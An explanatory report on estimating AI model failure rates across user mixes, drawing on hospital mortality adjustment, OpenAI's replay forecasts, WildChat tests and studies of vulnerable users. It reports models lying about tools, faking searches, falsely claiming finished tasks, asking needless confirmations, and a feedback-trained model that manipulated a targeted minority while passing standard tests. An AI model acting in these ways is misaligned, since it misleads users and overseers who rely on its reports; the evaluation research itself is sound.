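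The effect was much smaller in real data from 61 Dutch hospitals. Pouw and colleagues recalculated each hospital's ratio as if it had the average share of urgent patients. The ratios changed by between −2.6% and 5.5%, and no hospital moved into or out of the groups with significantly high or low death rates. But the urgent share at these hospitals ranged only from 38% to 76%. The share of people in distress differs 25-fold between mixes A and B, so the effect may be much larger for AI products.

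NHS England acknowledges this limitation in *About the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)*, where it tells readers not to use the ratio to rank or directly compare trusts, which each run one or more hospitals. The latest figures, in NHS England's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026), cover 118 trusts and about 282,000 deaths. Eleven trusts had more deaths than expected and eight had fewer. NHS England describes a high ratio as a "smoke alarm" that calls for investigation, not as a measure of poor care.

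### The constant risk fallacy

Adjustment assumes that a characteristic carries the same risk everywhere. Nicholl coined the term "constant risk fallacy" for relying on this assumption when it is false. The danger is greatest when the recorded characteristic is a stand-in for the real cause. For example, a degree indicated something different about a person's circumstances when few people went to university.

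Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios*, show how differences in record-keeping can cause the problem. Two imaginary hospitals each admit 7,000 equally ill patients, and 1,500 die at each. One hospital records all its patients' other illnesses, and the other leaves many out. The adjustment predicts 1,500 deaths at the first hospital but only 743 at the second, because its patients look healthier on paper. Actual deaths as a percentage of predicted deaths are therefore 100 and 202, so the adjustment makes the second hospital look twice as deadly even though the raw comparison was fair.

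An AI company could have the same problem with a classifier. Suppose the companionship app's classifier misses half of the conversations with people in distress and records them as writing and coding. The reference rates then predict about 91 failures per 100,000 instead of 141. If the actual number is 141, the app's ratio is 155, although its model is no worse than the reference. A company could also improve its ratio by labeling more ordinary conversations as distress, since that raises the predicted number of failures.

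Mohammed and colleagues then looked for this problem at four English hospitals, whose published ratios ranged from 88 to 143. They tested whether each characteristic had the same relationship with death at every hospital. Age, sex and the poverty of a patient's neighborhood looked safe to use. Two characteristics with a large influence on the ratios did not:

- The hospital with the lowest ratio recorded the most diagnoses per patient, which made its patients look sicker. Other measures, such as length of stay, did not suggest that they were. As all four hospitals recorded more diagnoses over time, the differences in how recorded illness related to death shrank.
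- Hospitals used emergency admission differently. Between 10.4% and 20.4% of emergency patients went home or died on the day they arrived. Their death rate was 46 per 1,000, compared with 107 per 1,000 for emergency patients who stayed longer. A hospital that admits many people with minor problems therefore gets credit for treating emergencies that aren't very dangerous.

The researchers concluded that claims linking these ratios to quality of care were "less than credible". The team at Imperial College London that had developed the ratios disagreed. In *Monitoring mortality*, Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009) accepted that poor recording affects the ratios, but argued that the size of the effect is what matters and called the two-hospital example extreme and artificial.

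Later evidence partly supports them. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* cites a finding that leaving recorded illnesses out of the adjustment changed the ratio by more than 5 points at only 16% of trusts. *Developing a summary hospital mortality index* (2012) found that letting characteristics interact in the model did little to change hospitals' relative results. Raw figures would be a poor alternative, because 5.5% of emergency patients died, compared with 0.8% of planned admissions. So adjustment probably improves most hospital comparisons, but a change of more than 5 points at one trust in six is enough to make a ranking unreliable.

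### Choosing strata

A characteristic affects the adjustment only if it predicts failure and is more common in one mix than the other. Dividing conversations by day of the week, for instance, would not change the adjusted rate if the model failed equally often every day. Finer strata make the cases within each stratum more alike, but leave some strata with few or no tests.

Mohammed and colleagues suggest checking whether a recorded value would change if the same patient went to a different hospital. Age would not, but the number of recorded illnesses might. The equivalent check for a chatbot is whether the same request would fall in the same stratum if a different model had answered it. The user's first message passes this check, but the length of the conversation may not, because a confusing model can make people ask more questions. Adjusting for length would then hide a problem the model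 caused.

Classifying distress from the whole conversation carries a similar risk, since a model that upsets people would appear to have started with more distressed users. Using only the user's early messages avoids this but misses people who mention their distress later. A developer could calculate the rate both ways and see whether the choice matters.

When there are thousands of possible combinations, analysts can group cases by predicted risk. Nicholl and colleagues tried this on about 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals, using a model with more than 5,000 combinations of characteristics:

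1. They used all the hospitals' data to predict each patient's risk of death.
2. They divided patients into groups of increasing risk, with about the same number of deaths in each.
3. They calculated every hospital's death rate in each group.
4. They averaged those rates in the proportions of all patients nationally.

Every hospital lacked patients in some of the original combinations, but grouping by predicted risk largely avoids empty groups. Two of the eight worst hospitals under conventional direct standardization were not among the worst 40 under the new method. About ten groups were enough, since they produced almost the same ranking as 25. An AI developer could group requests in the same way, but would need many more failures than the 23 in the invented test, which would leave only about two in each of ten groups. Grouping by predicted risk also would not correct bad records.

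Developers can also compare failure rates in the same stratum across two products, as Mohammed and colleagues did across hospitals. If distress conversations fail 4% of the time in one product and 2% in the other, a developer needs about 1,100 of them from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With only 200 from each, finding no significant difference would be weak evidence that the rates are the same. If there is a difference, someone still has to find out whether it comes from the users, the records or the model's behavior.

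### Deployment-weighted AI scores

AI researchers have begun to propose scores weighted for particular uses. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) combines accuracy on four benchmarks into one score, with weights of 40% and 30% for two sets of math problems, 20% for science questions and 10% for questions that invite common misconceptions. The weights are illustrative and do not come from a measured use mix. The paper also recalculates the results with other weights, including equal ones, and warns against treating small differences in the weighted score as decisive.

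Zhang and colleagues weight each benchmark question by dividing its category's share in the deployment by that category's share in the benchmark, as in the companionship example. They assume that a model is equally accurate within a category in both settings. They also work out how to combine these weights with automatic scores, but their experiments test only the accuracy estimates for separate categories, not the weighted score.

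Weighting of this kind would correct the mismatch in Gans's bridge example, where someone crossing covers more of the distance on long spans than a simple average of the spans implies. Gans also shows that an average may not be enough for people with a lot at stake, because if large errors harm them disproportionately more than small ones, they may prefer a model with fewer extreme errors over one with the same average.

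Which model looks better can depend on the weights. Compared with model X, the reference model in the ratios above, model Y has 10 more failures per 100,000 writing and coding conversations and 1,000 fewer per 100,000 distress conversations. If writing and coding make up about 90% of use, X is better only when the distress share is below 0.9%. The general assistant's true share is 0.2%, which favors X. But the classifier described earlier would report 1.2% because of false alarms, and a score using that share would favor Y. Publishing the 0.9% break-even point with the score would let readers see how much the ranking depends on the measured mix.

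### When to withhold an adjusted figure

Whether an adjusted figure is good enough depends on the claim it is meant to support. With an interval of roughly 68 to 293, the owner of the general assistant could tentatively say that the companionship app would have fewer than 300 failures per 100,000 conversations, but not that it would have fewer than 200. If part of the target use has no tests, the owner should publish a range instead of a single number.

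Evidence that the records have changed is a stronger reason not to reweight. Even a real change in the population does not justify reweighting if the records have also become unreliable. In the music-streaming example, the database fault made reweighting less accurate than no adjustment. Leest and colleagues found that reweighting also did worse when customers' behavior and the records changed together, with an average error of 0.11 compared with 0.06 for assuming no change.

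When a language model does the grading, evaluators can use Landesberg and Narayan's check against a trusted grader to decide whether to report a score level. Landesberg and Narayan warn that errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average difference between the two graders. When subgroup results matter, they therefore suggest also checking the difference within each tenth of the scores.

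The companionship company could test the estimate of 141 per 100,000 by reviewing 5,000 random conversations from its own app. If the estimate is right, the company should find about 7 failures. Fewer than 2 or more than 13 would be a good reason to reject the estimate. A result from 2 to 13 would be weaker evidence in its favor, because a true rate of 200 per 100,000 would produce about 10 failures and would usually give a result in the same range.

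A developer that rejects an adjusted figure can still publish the number of tests and failures in each stratum. The companionship company could then see that the estimate for people in distress came from only 200 conversations, and decide to test more such conversations before launch.

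## How well have forecasts from past traffic matched later deployments?

When a company is about to replace one AI model with another, people's conversations with the old model are a good sample of how they will use the new one. If the new model writes replies in those conversations, graders can count its failures before any customer sees it. OpenAI has used this method on several releases and checked some of the forecasts against later traffic. Most of its forecasts for GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026, were within a factor of two of the observed rate. But one was 21 times too low, and overall the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming the previous model's failure rates would persist.

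### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method in five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has recorded before.
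4. Have a grading model count each known kind of failure. The share of replies with that failure is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The forecast combines the old mix of uses (wᵢ) with the new model's failure rates (rᵢ), while the actual rate depends on the mix after release (wᵢ\*):

forecast = Σ wᵢrᵢ and actual rate = Σ wᵢ\*rᵢ

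A random sample of past traffic already contains each kind of use in its old proportion, so nobody has to define the kinds or measure their shares. The simplest alternative is to forecast that the old model's failure rates will persist, which uses both the old shares and the old model's rates.

The study tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1% and 5.4%), but it classified at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests.

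Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies before and after release. Using the same grader keeps the definition of failure the same, but it hides any mistake the grader makes consistently.

### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues compared forecast and observed rates for 60 combinations of failure and release. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same at any level. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so if a failure happens 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7.

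The table shows nine of the 20 results that Williams and colleagues report for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies. The last two columns show the factor by which each forecast was too high or too low.

| Failure | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed | Error of forecast | Error of assuming the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
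| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
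| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted it to within 5%. The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for something.

The high correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Some failures are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that separates common failures from rare ones will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both. The simulation was within a factor of two for 15 of the 20 failures, and the old rates were for 13.

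Before looking at GPT-5.4's traffic, the researchers registered a stricter test, which scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of failures. The simulation scored better than the old rates for 11 of the 20 types of failure but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce an average at least this favorable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time.

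A few common failures dominate that average. The simulation did better on lying about tools and worse on made-up facts by almost the same amount, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference. With only 20 failures and one release, the test could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Still, it shows that OpenAI had no good reason at that point to prefer the simulated rates for every failure.

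The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two mistakes, including a mistyped old rate for made-up facts (74 instead of 267.7) that had made the simulation look better by comparison. The forecasts did not improve significantly on the old rates in any version (p = 0.64 for the original forecasts, 0.20 for the revised ones and 0.66 after the corrections).

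### Which failures will become more common?

A developer deciding whether to release a model may care more about which failures will increase than about their exact rates. The simulation was much better at predicting these increases than OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts from conversations where earlier models misbehaved.

The comparison covers nine kinds of disallowed content over three successive releases. In 13 cases, the observed rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of 7 of these changes, and the simulation correctly predicted 12. Its one wrong prediction was that GPT-5.2 would produce less disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.1. The rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies.

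Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts were about extremism. The models never failed on the extremism prompts, so their scores stayed the same while the failure rate in real conversations rose, fell, and rose again. The simulation predicted all three changes.

For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, which is not much better than guessing. Some of these changes were tiny, such as a rise from 11.3 to 11.4 per 100,000, so their direction may be due to chance.

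Researchers can also use difficult prompts to forecast the rate itself, if they can convert scores on those prompts into rates for ordinary use. Williams and colleagues fitted a separate conversion for each type of failure using the three earlier models. This worked reasonably well for harassment, where the forecast was closer to the observed rate than the simulation's. But GPT-5.4 made no mistakes on the difficult prompts about nonviolent crime, so its forecast was 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the observed rate was 11.4.

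The simulation was more accurate for 6 of the 9 kinds of content (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirming their hypothesis, because they corrected the conversion after seeing the outcomes. They also estimated the conversion from only three earlier models, a very small sample.

The simulation was also more accurate than the old rates for 8 of the 11 GPT-5.4 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison is somewhat biased against the old rates, since assuming no change is wrong by at least that factor for every failure in the group. For the nine failures that changed less, the simulation was more accurate only three times. A developer doesn't know in advance which group a failure will belong to, so it may be sensible to use the simulation to look for large changes and keep the old rate where it shows none.

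### Why one forecast was 21 times too low

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations changed or because the simulation did not reproduce the conditions in which ChatGPT runs. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If the test environment were perfect, this replay would give the rate observed in real use, apart from chance. The total error is then a product:

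forecast/observed = (forecast/own replay) × (own replay/observed)

Suppose the observed rate is 30 per 100,000, replaying the new model's own conversations gives 20, and replaying the old model's conversations gives 10. The replay environment makes the forecast too low by a factor of 1.5 and the change in conversations by another factor of 2, for a total factor of 3. If the two errors had been in opposite directions, they would have partly canceled and made the method look more accurate than it is.

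The test environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they say they have since fixed. Chance is unlikely to explain the error on calculator hacking. If the simulation used about 200,000 replies, as the size of the GPT-5.2 sample suggests, that forecast came from about three cases. Even a true rate of 5 per 100,000 would produce so few only about 1% of the time.

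The 2.5-fold figure is the study's most direct evidence on whether a rate measured on one mix applies to another, because only the conversations differ, while the model, graders and test environment stay the same. It is reassuring compared with 21-fold, but it exceeds both a twofold safety margin and the average gap between English and Spanish answers about voting.

The two sets of conversations differ in more than what people asked. Each replayed conversation contains the old model's earlier replies, so replaying it would miss a new model's tendency to lead users into trouble gradually. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments but found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

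The researchers also found that failure rates often varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next. OpenAI was changing ChatGPT's instructions during the same period, so the shifts did not come only from users. Still, recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts than the long historical sample the researchers used.

### WildChat as a harder test

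Successive versions of ChatGPT have much the same users making much the same requests. The GPT-5.4 forecasts used conversations from December and January, and the researchers measured the outcome between one and three weeks after the March release. The mix of uses changed only slightly, and people had little time to discover new uses for the model.

WildChat, the public collection of conversations, is a harder test. The version OpenAI used contains conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had three newer models write the last reply in 100,000 of them. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT conversations.

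An average error below 3-fold is surprisingly good for data this old. As before, though, much of the accuracy probably comes from knowing which failures are common. Comparing models on the same kind of failure removes this advantage. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so someone choosing a model this way would still be wrong more than a third of the time.

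*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. About 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of 11 of the rate in real traffic, and the correlation was 0.65. With an estimate of 10 failures per 100,000, the true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 100. When tested on WildChat, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at roughly the rate seen in real use, even though the original conversations came from models without that problem.

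The estimates were worst for six kinds of failure connected with tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report that the estimation errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the others. They must have calculated that ratio differently from their average error of 3.6-fold across eight kinds of misaligned behavior, because those eight include all six. The ratio suggests that WildChat has a problem with such tasks, but it is weaker evidence of how large the problem is. About two-thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

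A model's private reasoning helps a grader recognize deception, but outside researchers usually can't see it. In the main study, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behavior from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. The lack of recent conversations involving tool use may therefore be a greater obstacle for outsiders.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. On the 11 models that both covered, their ranking agreed almost perfectly with one from Petri, Anthropic's system for testing models in invented scenarios. But this shows only that the two tests agree, because nobody compared the scores with real traffic from the other companies. The WildChat grader was also an OpenAI model.

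### Later forecasts

OpenAI had used the method before publishing the study. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) forecast harassment in about 56 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.5, but it described the method as experimental and warned that the estimates had biases that were sometimes significant.

In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast a harassment rate of 8.6 per 100,000 for the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet it found no significant difference in harassment between simulations of the two models. Most of the sixfold drop between the two documents must therefore come from changes in how OpenAI simulated or graded the conversations. OpenAI acknowledged that its method had changed too much for a fair check of the GPT-5.5 forecasts.

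The July document partly addresses bias in the simulation by comparing simulations of two models. From this comparison, OpenAI predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and roughly a 40% fall in bad replies about mental health. The bias cancels out only if it affects both models equally, which is less likely if they use tools differently.

The simulation seems to have improved. When OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to replay its own conversations, the median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behavior. No calculator hacking appeared in the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. That result would be more convincing if OpenAI also showed that the new version of the simulation reproduces the rate the old one missed.

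Coding agents are harder to simulate because they edit files, run programs and contact other computers. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues gave that second model the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. When a model was asked to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these resources and 49.5% with them; guessing would give 50%.

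Some evidence suggests that these forecasts work. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously harmful actions more often than GPT-5.5 inside OpenAI, and the company then saw an increase of similar size in its employees' real traffic, though it did not give the two figures. In the test of GPT-6 Astra on employees' past coding tasks, OpenAI forecast about 53% fewer flags for such actions than with GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model had 34 flags, which implies about 72 for the old one.

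### Uses the forecasts leave out

The main study covered only part of ChatGPT's use. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, software that uses the models through the developer interface, OpenAI employees' conversations and temporary chats. They also excluded users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and any conversation with an attached file. The sample would therefore miss a patient's conversation about an uploaded scan, or a temporary chat about something embarrassing. The forecasts may still be reasonable for such conversations, but the study contains no evidence either way.

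A sample of this size also cannot measure very rare failures. OpenAI says the method is unsuitable for behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million replies would probably not appear in a simulation of a million, yet it would happen about 100 times a day in a service that sends a billion replies daily.

For new kinds of misbehavior, the researchers set a detection threshold of about 3 in 100,000 replies, or about 20 occurrences on average in the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations they examined after release. They assumed their search would find anything that appeared at least 10 times, and it found nothing new. Calculator hacking is the only new misbehavior they report from these releases, and their search of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have caught it before release. But they ran that search afterward, and the behavior was fairly common,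 so this result is weak evidence that the method would catch something rarer.

All these comparisons come from OpenAI and concern its own models. Outsiders can compare the registered forecasts with the published results, but they can't regrade the private conversations. Williams and colleagues encourage other AI companies to check how well public data predicts their own models' behavior.

A company that builds products on someone else's model could also run the test on its own past conversations. Suppose a hospital has 20,000 conversations from an assistant and wants to switch to a newer model. Replaying them would test the new model on the hospital's own mix of uses, which a test on ChatGPT's consumer traffic cannot do. If reviewers found no dangerous replies, the hospital could be 95% confident that the new model's rate on those conversations was below about 15 per 100,000. The hospital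 would still need to reproduce the assistant's instructions and access to patient records, since OpenAI's largest errors came from the test environment.

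## Which harms does an average rate hide?

In the invented mix A, conversations with people in acute distress make up 0.2% of the general assistant's conversations but produce about 18% of its failures (4.0 of the 22.8 per 100,000). A developer who tries to lower the average failure rate can therefore make the model worse for these people without noticing. For example, an update could halve the failure rate for writing and coding but raise it by a fifth for people in distress.

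| Stratum | Share of use | Old rate per 100,000 | New rate per 100,000 | Old contribution | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and coding | 90% | 10 | 5 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Health and law | 9.8% | 100 | 100 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Acute distress | 0.2% | 2,000 | 2,400 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| All conversations | 100% | | | **22.8** | **19.1** |

The average failure rate falls by 16%. In a service with 10 million conversations a month, total failures drop from 2,280 to 1,910, but failures with people in distress rise from 400 to 480. The failure rate for people in distress could have more than doubled, to 4,250 per 100,000 conversations, without raising the average above its original 22.8 per 100,000.

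A small group can suffer much of the harm because a model fails at a higher rate for its members, because each failure hurts them more, or because they use the model more and so run into more failures. A table of failure rates by group shows only whether the model fails at a higher rate for them.

### Estimates of users in crisis

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of users in crisis are small percentages. The tech newsletter Platformer converted them into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's total of more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) raised the total to more than 900 million but gave no new percentages. The last column below assumes the percentages stayed the same.

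| Possible signs in a given week | Share of users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so adding the rows together would count them more than once. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since mental illness is common among people who have never used it. OpenAI accepted some false alarms to catch a useful share of these conversations, and warned that its estimates might change significantly as its methods improved.

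These are numbers of people at risk, not of people whom ChatGPT failed. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable replies in real conversations by about 65% for mental health emergencies and for suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance, but it did not give the underlying rates. A fall from 2% to 0.7% and a fall from 20% to 7% are both reductions of 65%, but the second leaves ten times as many bad replies. Failures involving emotional reliance became more common again between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so that improvement may not be permanent.

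### Personal conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. One model screened out conversations where this was irrelevant, such as most coding, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. Confirming a user's belief in a government plot against them would count as severe.

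About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, about 1 in 2,100 to distort moral judgments, and about 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. The next table shows how often conversations on different subjects had moderate or severe potential of any kind. Its figures come from Anthropic's summary of the study and are a little higher than the rounded ones in the paper (9.5% instead of 8% for relationships, for example).

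| Subject | Moderate or severe potential | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | 9.5% | under 8% |
| Society and culture | 6.2% | under 8% |
| Healthcare and wellness | 5.6% | under 8% |
| Legal and government | 3% | under 8% |
| Business and finance | 1.2% | 26% |
| Software development | near 0% | 40% |

An average over all conversations would mostly reflect work and study, where the problem is rare. The shares for the 11 subjects add up to well over 100%, evidently because one conversation can have several subjects, so they can't serve directly as weights in that average.

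About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe user vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The more vulnerable the user appeared, the more often the conversation had moderate or severe potential for harm. Among these conversations, signs that harm had occurred, such as the user regretting a message Claude had drafted, were also more common when the user appeared more vulnerable.

These results are good evidence that the risk is concentrated, but they are not quite failure rates, because the study mostly measured the potential for harm. Some ratings also depend on the user as much as on Claude, since the potential to distort actions is rated severe when someone hands over many of their decisions. The same model rated both the user's vulnerability and the risk, so if it overrates risk when users seem distressed, the measured link between the two would be too strong. In validation, more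 than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. They expect rates to vary substantially between companies, so this figure is more useful as an illustration of scale than as an estimate for ChatGPT.

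### Training on users' approval

Users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained its model to earn thumbs-ups could therefore make the problem worse.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on feedback from simulated users. In one set of conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Even when only 2% of these users would reward a reply that encouraged the behavior, the model learned to recognize them and encourage them. It gave the other 98% appropriate advice.

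On standard tests of flattery and toxic language, this model scored the same as it had before the training. These tests did not contain the cues that triggered the harmful replies, so running more of them would not have revealed the problem. Adding conventional safety data to the training of similar models improved their test scores but did little to stop the harmful replies.

The experiment had no real users, and the model is now old. Later evidence from Sharma and colleagues is less alarming. They tested a preference model, which AI developers use in training to predict which replies people will like. They wrote 360 prompts intended to provoke disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and picked the one that the preference model scored highest. This did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies, so the preference model was much safer than the simulated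 feedback but did not correct the problem.

### The same advice for different people

A diet that is harmless for a healthy adult may be dangerous for someone with diabetes. If graders see only the diet, they will record the same result for both.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) studied this effect in health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Health and finance professionals wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another model, o3, rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, once without the user's profile and once with it.

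When the grader had no profile of the user, it gave the replies a score of about 5, which the scale labels "safe". It gave the same replies about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", when the profile described a highly vulnerable user. For users with low vulnerability it gave them 5 or 6, so the extra information did not lower every score.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether people could avoid this problem by telling the chatbot about themselves. They added up to five facts about the user to each question. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, but were still about a point lower than when the grader ignored the user's circumstances. The five facts people said they were most likely to share largely matched the five professionals considered most relevant, so a poor choice of facts does not explain the remaining gap.

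No human experts checked the grader's scores. Kempermann and colleagues are somewhat reassured by finding the same pattern for all three models and both subjects, but the same grader scored everything, so any bias it had against replies to vulnerable people would appear in all the results. The grader also had information that the tested models did not, so a low score may show that a model should have asked a question before giving advice, not that it ignored something the user had told it.

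If the pattern is real, a developer could measure the failure rate in every stratum and still miss these harms. The graders would also need to know who was asking.

### Failures that accumulate

Suppose 1,000 people receive a total of 100,000 replies in a month, and the model fails in one reply out of 1,000, whoever is using it. It will fail about 100 times. If each person receives 100 replies, about 9.5% of users will see at least one failure, and almost nobody will see five.

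Now suppose that 10 of these people receive 5,000 replies each and the other 990 share the remaining 50,000. The heavy users will see an average of five failures each, and the others an average of 0.05. One percent of the users will see half the failures, although the rate per reply is still 0.1% for everyone. Measuring the failure rate separately for heavy and light use would not reveal this, because the two rates are equal.

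Repeated failures with one person may also do more harm than the same number spread across many people. Someone who hears once that the neighbors are spying on them might doubt it, but after hearing it five times they might confront the neighbors. One failure can make another more likely. Sharma and colleagues found that most conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs escalated, as users built on what Claude had confirmed.

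Chatbot use appears to be very uneven. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of teenage users chat for more than three hours straight. If exactly 2% chatted for three hours on a typical day, they would account for 3.6 minutes of a 15-minute average, or about a quarter of teenagers' total time on ChatGPT.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) includes a randomized trial in which a few participants used ChatGPT far more than the study required and were more likely to report lower emotional well-being than at the start. Participants chose how much extra time to spend, so feeling worse may have led them to use it more. The researchers warn that effects on such a small group may not show up in a platform-wide average.

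Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards mostly examine individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. The study by Sharma and colleagues has a similar gap, because privacy restrictions limited it to single conversations. Someone who asked Claude to settle every argument with their partner, in a new conversation each time, might not stand out in the results.

### Standards and tests for the worst stratum

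The easiest remedy is to publish the highest rate in any stratum beside the average. For the update described earlier, readers would see the average fall from 22.8 to 19.1 and the highest rate rise from 2,000 to 2,400.

With many strata, though, the highest measured rate is probably high partly by chance. Suppose a developer tests 50 strata with 200 conversations each, and the true failure rate in every one is 1%. More often than not, at least one stratum will have six or more failures, a measured rate of at least 3%. The developer can reduce this problem by choosing a few important strata before the test, or by testing the worst one again with new conversations.

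A minimum standard is stricter because it sets a limit for each stratum, and good results elsewhere cannot make up for exceeding it. A regulator could also forbid updates that make any listed stratum worse, but small increases are hard to detect. A developer needs about 21,000 distress conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in their failure rate from 2% to 2.4%. Getting that many from a random sample of mix A takes about 10.5 million conversations per version. A doubling, as in the earlier comparison of two products, is much easier to detect, so a practical rule might have to allow smaller increases.

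Graders also have to agree on what counts as a failure. Clinicians who reviewed replies for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. With that much disagreement, whether a model meets a 1% limit could depend on who grades it.

Testing extra conversations with people in distress, the oversampling proposed earlier, avoids the need for a huge random sample. In August 2026, the nonprofit Transluce published a test made up almost entirely of conversations with simulated people in crisis. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model variants, or about 650 per variant. A random sample of mix A would need about 325,000 conversations to include 650 with people in distress.

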